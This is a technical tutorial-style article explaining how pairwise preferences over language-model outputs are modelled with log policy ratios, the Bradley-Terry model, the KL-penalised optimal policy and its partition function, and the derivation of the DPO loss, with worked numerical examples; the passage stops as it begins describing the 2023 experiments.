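# Modelling preferences over model outputs as probabilities: log policy ratios and the partition function

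## Policies, trajectories and comparison data

A preference model is a formula for the probability that a judge shown two items picks the first. Statisticians have applied such formulas to chess players, wines and universities. AI developers use them to train language models. They collect judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjust the language model to write more answers like the preferred ones. This requires a score for every answer and a rule that turns two scores into a probability.

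Developers used to get the score from a separate neural network trained for the purpose. Since 2023, a family of methods has computed it from the language model itself. These methods score an answer by how much more likely the model is to write it than a fixed copy of the model from before this training. Their formulas contain the partition function, a sum over every answer the model could write, which nobody can compute directly. This term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. Much of the theory concerns how to handle cases where it doesn't cancel.

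### The probability of a whole output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is a random draw from that distribution. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the ones before:

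π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and y₁ to y_T are its tokens. The product is exact and doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, because each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens.

In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. We write π, for "policy", for the model in training and π_ref for the reference policy, a fixed model that π is compared against. The reference policy is usually the model that training started from.

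Suppose the prompt is "Is the museum open?" and the output is "Not today", which we count as two tokens. A real model must also produce an end token, which adds one more factor. The numbers below are invented.

| | "Not" | "today", after "Not" | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Trained policy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Natural log of the ratio | 0.693 | 0.182 | 0.875 |

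Training has made this answer 2.4 times as likely. The log of that number, 0.875, is the log policy ratio:

log policy ratio = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The log policy ratio is positive for outputs that are more probable under the trained policy than under the reference, negative for those that are less probable, and zero for those that are equally probable under both. An output can have a high log policy ratio and still be unlikely. For example, an answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has a policy ratio of 1,000.

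People work with logs partly because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. In the bottom row of the table, the two token entries, 0.693 and 0.182, therefore add up to the figure for the whole output. Logs also keep very small probabilities from rounding to zero. A 500-token output whose tokens each had probability 0.5 would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning. Its log is about −347, which those numbers can represent. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that training code adds up token log-probabilities under each policy and then subtracts one total from the other.

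The same bookkeeping covers agents, meaning models that act over several steps, for instance by running a search and reading the results. Their whole record is a trajectory: the sequence of actions together with what the environment returned. For an ordinary chat answer the trajectory is just the string of tokens. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a policy's likelihood of a trajectory τ as

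π(τ) = π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)

where a_t is the action at step t and s_t is the state, the situation the policy faces at that moment. Only the policy's own choices enter the product. The chance that a search engine returns a particular page does not. A language model without tools has no such outside chance to leave out, since each new state is the old text plus one more token.

A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good output y is as an answer to prompt x, with higher being better. In a small example, a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is the one the reference policy writes least often. With only three responses, we can compute sums over all possible responses, which is infeasible for a real model.

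### Where comparisons come from

In practice, developers have comparison data rather than rewards. Each record holds a prompt, two outputs and a label for the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the winner as y_w and the loser as y_l, and most later work uses the same notation.

The label may come from a person. Lambert describes interfaces in which a worker reads two answers and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Workers can mark a tie on a five-point scale but must choose a side on an eight-point scale. Training commonly uses only which answer they preferred, even when they also record how strongly they prefer it.

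The comparison may also come from another model. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for this sort of training now use a strong model to rate the outputs of other models. The data for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, use a cruder rule in which answers from Qwen 3 32B are preferred to those from Qwen 3 0.6B, a far smaller model in the same series.

The preference may also come from a test. In mathematics, a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one, and a program can check which answer is correct. Lambert gives another case, a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can prompt a model once with the constraint and once without it, then store both poems as responses to the full request and mark the one written with the constraint as preferred.

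All these labels are relative, so a label marks one answer in a pair as better even when both are correct or both are wrong.

One problem with asking judges for a score out of ten, rather than a comparison between two answers, is calibration. Two judges may agree about every answer and still use different parts of the scale, and a single judge may grow stricter over an afternoon. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured how much such things matter by running seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. They randomly gave each person either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numerical answers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

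Comparing was faster and less error-prone than scoring in all seven tasks. For the areas of circles, direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time and comparisons derived from scores 18%. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for those derived from scores, and the median times were 84 seconds for comparing and 305 for scoring. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare things by scoring each one in their heads first. If they did, the scores should hold at least as much information as the comparisons, since anyone can derive an ordering from two scores but not the reverse.

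It is less clear how far this carries over to judging a model's answers. The most similar task was rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and it showed the smallest advantage in accuracy, with error rates of 29% against 31%. Taglines have no true score, so "error" here meant disagreement among the judges. The gain in speed was clearer, at 251 seconds against 342.

Comparisons are less noisy than scores, but each one yields only a single bit, whereas a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that when judgements are evenly spread, the estimation error depends on the number of items and the number of judgements in the same way for both methods. The better method therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, and collecting more data won't change which one is better.

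### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from comparisons back to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption uses the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0 it gives 0.5. At z = 1 it gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 0.73, and at z = 2 it gives 0.88. Negative inputs mirror positive ones, so z = −1 gives 0.27. The Bradley-Terry model applies this curve to the difference between two scores. If y₁ and y₂ have scores s₁ and s₂, then

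P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

With rewards as the scores, response C beats response B with probability 0.73 because the gap is 1, and B beats A with the same probability. C beats A with probability 0.88. The odds multiply along the chain. Each gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the odds of C over A are about 2.7 × 2.7, or roughly 7.4 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the model, and collects many other derivations. The Elo rating used in chess is closely related, and a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

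Chess was in fact the first application. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again independently in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests. He wanted a way to run experiments, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, put it, "when no natural measuring scale is available". The 1952 paper has an example with roast pork from pigs on three diets. Two tasters each compared every pair of diets five times. For the first taster, diet 1 won once in its ten comparisons, while diets 2 and 3 won seven times each. Bradley and Terry gave each diet a positive "worth", which is exp(s) in the notation above, and the best-fitting worths for this taster were 0.053, 0.474 and 0.474. Diet 2 should then beat diet 1 with probability 0.474/(0.474 + 0.053), or 0.90. (The second taster liked diet 1 best.)

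The formula doesn't specify where the scores come from. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared short stretches of behaviour and scored each stretch by summing the rewards at its steps. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* uses the policy's likelihood of a trajectory, raised to a power α, as the trajectory's worth, so the score is α log π(τ). This is close to a log policy ratio but has no reference policy.

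Whether people's choices really follow this curve is an empirical matter. One mathematical property of the model, however, holds regardless. Only the difference between the scores enters, so adding the same constant c to both changes nothing:

exp(s₁ + c) / (exp(s₁ + c) + exp(s₂ + c)) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

since the factor exp(c) appears in every term and cancels. Scores of 1 and 2 give the same 0.73 as scores of 101 and 102. Multiplication is different: doubling both scores doubles the gap, and the probability rises to 0.88.

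Comparisons cannot show where zero lies on the scale, however many are collected, so anyone who fits the model has to pick a zero by convention. Bradley made the worths add up to one. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. Language models allow more freedom, because the two outputs in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so the constant added to their rewards can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent whenever their difference depends on the prompt alone. The partition function also depends on the prompt alone and enters the reward formula as an added term, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. It does not cancel when an output has a numerical score but no second output to compare it with.

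### Fitting a reward model, then optimising it

Training from comparisons began with agents in games and simulations. Early researchers asked people to compare whole trajectories in small problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to Atari games and simulated robots, using video clips of one to two seconds. People could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them, and they typically answered in three to five seconds. The system fitted a reward function to these answers while training a policy to maximize the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

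Rafailov and colleagues, before proposing their alternative, describe how the same idea was applied to language models in two main stages. Developers start with a model already trained on good example answers, sample pairs of outputs from it and have people choose the better one in each pair. In the first stage they train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is 0.31 when the winner scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. In the second stage the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The procedure works, but developers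 have to train several models and keep sampling new text throughout the second stage, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as complex and often unstable.

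## The best policy under a KL penalty and its partition function

The second of these stages, maximising reward under a KL penalty, has an exact mathematical solution. For any reward function, reference policy and penalty strength, a short formula gives the policy that training is meant to reach. Everything in the formula is easy to compute except the partition function, which is one number per prompt.

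### The objective

Fix a prompt x. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average log policy ratio over the outputs that π writes:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

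The number β sets how much reward a policy must gain to justify each unit of divergence. At β = 1, it must gain at least one unit. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. They say the penalty keeps the reward model on familiar text and also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

The example with responses A, B and C has reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, a policy that copies the reference has an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty, so J = 0.7. A policy that always writes C has a reward of 2 but a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61, so J = 0.39. Always giving the best answer is worse here than not training, and the optimal policy lies between the two.

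### Deriving the optimum

Both parts of the objective are averages over the outputs of π, so we can put them under one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

This looks almost like a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the denominator, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to one. Their sum is the partition function:

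Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by this sum turns the denominator into a proper policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Now replace the denominator in J with Z(x) π*(y|x). The factor Z(x) is the same for every output, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore π*, and its score is β log Z(x), the soft value V(x).

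In the example at β = 1, the three terms of Z are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478, so Z = 2.793. Dividing each term by Z gives π* = 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. V is log 2.793 = 1.027.

The last line of the derivation also gives the score of every other policy, which falls short of V by exactly β times its divergence from π*:

| Policy, at β = 1 | Average reward | KL from π_ref | J | KL from π* |
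|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| One third each | 1.000 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.097 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| π* | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 1.027 in every row, up to rounding. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves this identity for bounded rewards. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to tasks with many steps, where the divergence is between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. The same paper traces the objective to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older family of methods whose reference policy is uniform.

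The derivation lets us choose the probabilities for each prompt freely, but a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it may only come close to π*. Also, any output with probability zero under π_ref keeps probability zero under π*. This limit is mostly theoretical because language models give every token a non-zero probability, but an output that is extremely rare under the reference still needs a very large reward to become common.

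### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logs of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + V(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, and adding V = 1.027 to each recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. Reward minus penalty is therefore 1.027 for each response. These values must be equal at an optimum, because if one response had a higher value than another, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the policy.

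V(x) is the added term that cancels between two answers to the same prompt.

We can't work out V from π* and π_ref alone. If we add 5 to every reward, each term of Z grows by a factor of exp(5/β), so Z grows by the same factor and V rises by 5. But π* doesn't change, because the factor appears in both its numerator and its denominator. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds for any constant that depends only on the prompt. We can't recover such a constant from comparison data either.

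### What β does to the optimum

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) calls π* a "tilted" version of the reference policy, though its β is the inverse of the one here. Tilting multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 10, the example's probabilities change only slightly, from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227. At β = 0.1, C has a probability of 0.9999. As β grows without limit, π* approaches the reference policy, and as β shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the outputs with the highest reward.

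Only the ratio r/β enters the formula, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both the rewards and β by ten gives the same π*.

### Why the sum is out of reach

The sum in Z has one term for every possible output. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) describes the same difficulty in an earlier kind of text model, which multiplies a language model's probabilities by an exponential score and must rescale the results. With a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and outputs 40 tokens long, the sum has 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸. Each additional token multiplies the number of terms by 50,096. Forty tokens is about two sentences, while a modern model's answer to a mathematics problem can be thousands of tokens long.

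Each term in the partition function also takes compute, because a developer has to run the reference policy over the output to get its probability and then get a reward for the output, often from another large network.

Z is usually finite. If no reward exceeds r_max, then each factor exp(r/β) is at most exp(r_max/β), and so is their weighted average.

### Z as an average

The weights in the sum are the reference policy's own probabilities. That makes Z an average, namely the average of exp(r/β) over outputs that π_ref writes. We can estimate an average from a sample. Draw n outputs from π_ref, score them, average the n values of exp(r/β), then take the log and multiply by β:

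estimate of V(x) = β log [(1/n) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β)]

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, simplify the average further by grouping together all outputs with the same reward. If P_ref(r|x) is the probability that an output from the reference policy earns reward r, then

Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) exp(r/β)

The text of the outputs has dropped out. If a thousand different texts all had C's reward of 2 and shared its probability of 0.2, Z would still be 2.793 at β = 1. Statisticians call the average of exp(t × r), seen as a function of t, the moment-generating function of r, and Z is the value of this function at t = 1/β. For many standard distributions the function has a known formula. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is correct with probability p. Then

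Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Z = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), which gives V = μ + σ²/(2β)

So Z is easy to compute if the distribution of rewards is known. QRPO, the training method that Matrenok and colleagues propose, transforms the rewards so that their distribution is known in advance. They also point out that, under mild conditions, knowing Z at every β determines the whole distribution of rewards. Therefore, no single formula for Z can cover arbitrary rewards.

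### How many samples an estimate needs

The exponential makes V hard to estimate by sampling. If the example had a fourth response that the reference policy produces once in a million times and that earns a reward of 4, it would make no visible difference to V at β = 10. At β = 0.1, its factor would be exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷. After division by a million, its term would still be about 2,400 times as large as the other three together, and V would rise from 1.84 to 2.62. A developer who draws a thousand samples would miss this response 99.9% of the time and get an estimate close to 1.84, and nothing in those samples would suggest a problem.

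Matrenok and colleagues calculated how bad this can get. They assume that for a given prompt the rewards of the reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the samples are independent. The estimate of Z then has a standard deviation, relative to Z itself, of

√[(exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n]

The ratio σ/β determines how many samples are needed. When it is 1, about 170 samples bring the relative error down to 10%. When σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 10, and it takes about exp(100) samples just to make the noise as small as the quantity being estimated. The paper gives this as roughly 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt, though exp(100) is closer to 3 × 10⁴³. Matrenok and colleagues argue that other distributions with a long right tail have the same problem.

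The count also depends on measuring error by the variance, which is a strict measure here. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate averages under one distribution from samples of another is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two, and that counts based on variance are often far too high. Its proof that fewer samples are not enough uses the ratio of the estimated Z to the true one, which is the quantity at issue here. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the counts differ because a variance involves squared weights, so a few enormous and very rare weights dominate it, while a KL divergence averages the logs of the weights, which dampens them.

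For normal rewards, the divergence of π* from π_ref is σ²/(2β²), which is 50 in the case above, so the required sample size falls from exp(100) to about exp(50), or 5 × 10²¹. This figure is rough because the theorem fixes the exponent only to within some multiple of σ/β, which is 10 here. The outputs that matter most for Z have rewards about ten standard deviations above the reference policy's average, so a realistic sample still won't contain one. The true V is 5 above the average reward, but the best of a thousand samples would typically be about 3.2 above it, and the estimate can never exceed the best reward in the sample.

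A small β alone doesn't make Z hard to estimate, though. In the original three-response example at β = 0.1, the divergence of π* from the reference is 1.61, and exp(1.61) is about 5. A handful of samples is enough because the reference policy already produces the best response a fifth of the time.

Sampling is often a practical way to estimate Z for tasks with pass-or-fail rewards. The only unknown in Z is then the success rate p, and a number of samples several times 1/p gives a fair estimate of it. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimated V for mathematics problems from eight samples per prompt. When they varied the number from 1 to 32, the trained model's test accuracy levelled off at about eight. Their error bound contains the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v, where the reference policy's success rate is at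 least v on every prompt. If the reference policy solves every problem at least 5% of the time, this factor can't exceed 20, however small β is.

The condition on v matters. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, there is a 92% chance that eight samples will all be wrong, which makes the estimate of V 0. At β = 0.001 the true value is 0.995, so the estimate is off by almost the whole range of the reward. At β = 0.5 the true value is only 0.03, so the error is small. Brantley and colleagues used 0.5 to estimate V and 0.001 for the training that followed. The larger β keeps the estimate stable, but it gives the V for a much stronger penalty than the one they trained with.

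The estimates of V also tend to be too low. Averaging the samples gives the right Z in the long run, but the log of a noisy average is, on average, below the log of the true Z. Brantley and colleagues show that with pass-or-fail rewards this bias shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows, again provided the success rate isn't close to zero.

### Bounds on V, and an approximation

We can bound V(x) = β log Z(x), the best score any policy can get, without computing Z(x). It is at least the reference policy's average reward, because the reference policy itself gets that average with no penalty. It is at most the maximum reward, because no policy can get more than the maximum and the penalty is never negative. In the example, V therefore lies between 0.7 and 2 at every β.

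V moves from one end of this range to the other as β changes. Raising β never reduces the penalty on a fixed policy, so the best achievable score never rises. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) study the same function in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, with a model's errors on its training examples in place of rewards, and show that it moves from the average to the maximum as 1/β goes from zero to infinity. The estimate from samples likewise approaches the highest reward in the sample as β goes to zero and the sample average as β goes to infinity, as Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*.

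For small β there is a sharper lower bound. Consider a policy that writes only outputs with the maximum reward, in the same proportions as the reference policy does. If those outputs have a total probability of q under π_ref, the policy's divergence is log(1/q), and so

max − β log(1/q) ≤ V ≤ max

With q = 0.2 and β = 0.1, V lies between 1.839 and 2. The actual value is 1.839, so the lower bound is almost exact.

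For large β, the opposite case, we can expand the exponential. When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β + r²/(2β²). Averaging over the reference policy's outputs gives

Z ≈ 1 + mean(r)/β + mean(r²)/(2β²)

The log of 1 + u is approximately u − u²/2. Applying this and keeping terms up to 1/β² leaves

log Z ≈ mean(r)/β + [mean(r²) − mean(r)²]/(2β²)

The square bracket is the variance of the rewards. Multiplying by β gives

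V ≈ mean(r) + variance(r)/(2β)

The next term depends on how lopsided the rewards are and shrinks as 1/β². For normally distributed rewards all the further terms are zero, and the approximation is exact at every β. The example has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.61:

| β | V | Mean + variance/(2β) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.027 | 1.005 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.839 | 3.750 | 0.7 |

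At β = 10 the approximation is correct to three decimals, and the mean alone is only 0.03 too low. At β = 1 the approximation is still good, but the mean is much too low. At β = 0.1 the approximation is almost twice the maximum reward, which the true value cannot exceed. The approximation works when β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, but developers often use small values of β.

Some training methods nevertheless use the mean reward in place of V. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) find that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the two agree only as the penalty becomes very strong. For a problem that the reference policy solves one time in ten, the mean reward is 0.1, while V at β = 0.1 is 0.77.

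## Pairwise preferences written as log policy ratios

A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can skip all of these estimates, because the soft value V(x) cancels between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on this cancellation.

### How the partition function cancels

Start from the formula that expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

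Write h(y) for the first term, the implicit reward, so that r(x,y) = h(y) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability P that y₁ beats y₂:

P = exp(h(y₁) + β log Z(x)) / [exp(h(y₁) + β log Z(x)) + exp(h(y₂) + β log Z(x))]

The exponential of a sum is a product, and exp(β log Z(x)) is Z(x) to the power β:

P = Z(x)^β exp(h(y₁)) / [Z(x)^β exp(h(y₁)) + Z(x)^β exp(h(y₂))]

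All three terms have the factor Z(x)^β, so it divides out:

P = exp(h(y₁)) / [exp(h(y₁)) + exp(h(y₂))]

This is the logistic function of h(y₁) − h(y₂). Written in full,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

Z cancels only because both outputs answer the same prompt. With two different prompts, the factors would be Z(x₁)^β and Z(x₂)^β, which would not cancel.

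In the three-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.529 and the reference policy gives it 0.2, so C's policy ratio is 2.65. B's ratio is 0.292/0.3, or 0.973. The odds that C is preferred to B are therefore 2.65/0.973 = 2.72, which is a probability of 0.73. The rewards, 2 for C and 1 for B, give the same probability, σ(2 − 1) = 0.73.

At β = 0.1 the probability that a judge prefers C to B must still be 0.73, because the rewards haven't changed, but the policy now writes C about 14,700 times as often as B. C's policy ratio is about 22,000 times B's, and raising that number to the power 0.1 gives 2.72 again. So a policy doesn't have to write two answers in the proportion in which judges prefer them. If β is small, it may almost never write B even though a judge picks C over B only 73% of the time.

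### The DPO loss

The formula so far describes π*, which we don't have. What we have is a set of labelled pairs. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusts it until the formula predicts the labels as well as possible. The loss on one pair, with winner y_w and loser y_l, is

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

and training minimises the average over all pairs. This is the ordinary loss for a reward model with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. Fitting it is a classification problem. The developer doesn't train a separate reward model and doesn't sample any new text during training.

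Each pair requires four log-probabilities, one for the winner and one for the loser under each of the two policies. The reference policy never changes, so a developer can compute its two log-probabilities for every pair in advance and then remove the reference policy from memory. Lambert estimates in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this halves peak memory use.

To see what training does with a pair, call the difference between the two implicit rewards the margin, u. The slope of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u). The trained policy affects u only through log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x), each multiplied by β, because the reference terms are fixed. Therefore

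gradient = −β σ(−u) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

where ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all of the model's weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The factor σ(−u) is a weight on the pair. It equals the probability that the current policy's formula assigns to the wrong result, so it is near 1 for a pair that the implicit rewards rank badly wrong, 0.5 when they are equal, and near 0 when they are confidently right. (An appendix to the paper by Rafailov and colleagues prints the weight with winner and loser swapped. The version in its main text is the correct one.)

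Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight from the method can make the language model degenerate. Without the weight, training pushes equally hard on a pair however well the policy already ranks it. Since a log-probability has no lower bound, training can keep lowering the losing response's probability indefinitely.

### One update, worked through

Suppose a judge prefers C to B, β = 1, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference. The policy has one adjustable number per response (a logit), and its probabilities are the exponentials of these logits, rescaled to add up to one. The bracket in the gradient is then 1 for C's logit, −1 for B's and 0 for A's. The weight starts at 0.5, so an update with a step size of 1 raises C's logit by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5.

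| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| π(C) | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| π(B) | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| π(A) | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| Implicit reward of C | 0 | 0.488 |
| Implicit reward of B | 0 | −0.512 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.000 |
| Predicted probability that C beats B | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The first loss, 0.693, is log 2. Every pair has this loss at the start of DPO training because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so every output has an implicit reward of zero. A's probability falls slightly, even though A wasn't in the pair, because the three probabilities must add up to one.

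If C also beats B in the next label, the weight is only 0.27. If B beats C, the weight is 0.73 and the push is in the opposite direction. Judges whose choices follow the true rewards pick C 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, so the average pushes, 0.73 × 0.27 in one direction and 0.27 × 0.73 in the other, cancel. The margin settles at 1, the true gap between the rewards, even though the calculation never uses the rewards themselves.

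That balance depends on having some labels that favour each output in a pair. Most datasets hold only one label per pair, so no opposing label limits the margin, and it can keep growing. A real network also uses the same weights for all its outputs, and an update can lower the winner's probability too, provided that the loser's falls further.

### Why the change of variables loses nothing

DPO requires the reward to be β times the log of the ratio of two probability distributions. This might seem to rule out some rewards that a separate reward model could learn.

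Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt form one class, since they predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class has exactly one member of the form β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Writing the reward in this form therefore doesn't restrict which preferences it can represent.

Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class, with Z(x) computed from that same reward, gives this member. In the example at β = 1, this gives −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 5, 6 and 7.

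What singles this member out is that its partition function equals 1. Put β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] into the definition of Z, and each term becomes

π_ref(y|x) × π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = π(y|x)

The terms are a policy's probabilities, which add up to one. The same fact shows that there can't be two such members. If two policies π and π′ gave rewards that differed by some f(x), then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every output. Summing both sides over all outputs gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero and the policies are the same.

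Counting the free numbers makes the result less surprising. Three responses have three rewards, but comparisons can reveal only two independent gaps between them, so they cannot determine a constant added to all three. A policy over three responses also has only two free numbers, because its probabilities must add up to one, and this requirement fixes the constant that comparisons leave open.

Conversely, any policy that gives every output a positive probability is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Lambert thinks people often miss this and mistake DPO for a method that trains a policy without learning any reward.

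In reinforcement learning, subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward doesn't change the best policy, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that without this subtraction the gradient estimates can be very noisy, which makes training unstable. Some earlier work subtracted the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a single-sample estimate of the term. Other work trained a second network to predict it. The implicit reward in DPO needs no such correction.

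### What the derivation assumes

The theorem requires β to be positive and π_ref to have full support, which means every possible output has a probability above zero. Without full support, the log policy ratio is undefined for some outputs. If π_ref gave C zero probability, the policy's implicit rewards could not express that judges like C best. Language models have full support, at least in theory.

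We need further assumptions to conclude that DPO finds the same policy as the two-stage procedure of fitting a reward model and then optimising against it. The judges' choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward. The comparisons must also link all the outputs, because labels on B and C alone would not determine A's reward. The network must be able to represent π*, and training must reach the minimum of the loss.

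With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the two-stage procedure and DPO would produce the same policy. In practice, data is limited and optimisation is imperfect, so they can make different errors. The two-stage procedure samples new outputs and relies on the reward model's estimates of their rewards, while DPO trains the policy only on the pairs in the dataset.

The partition function cancels for any two answers to the same prompt, whoever wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues still recommend a reference policy close to the model that wrote the answers. When that model isn't available, they first train a new one to imitate the preferred answers and use that new model as the reference.

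### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage.

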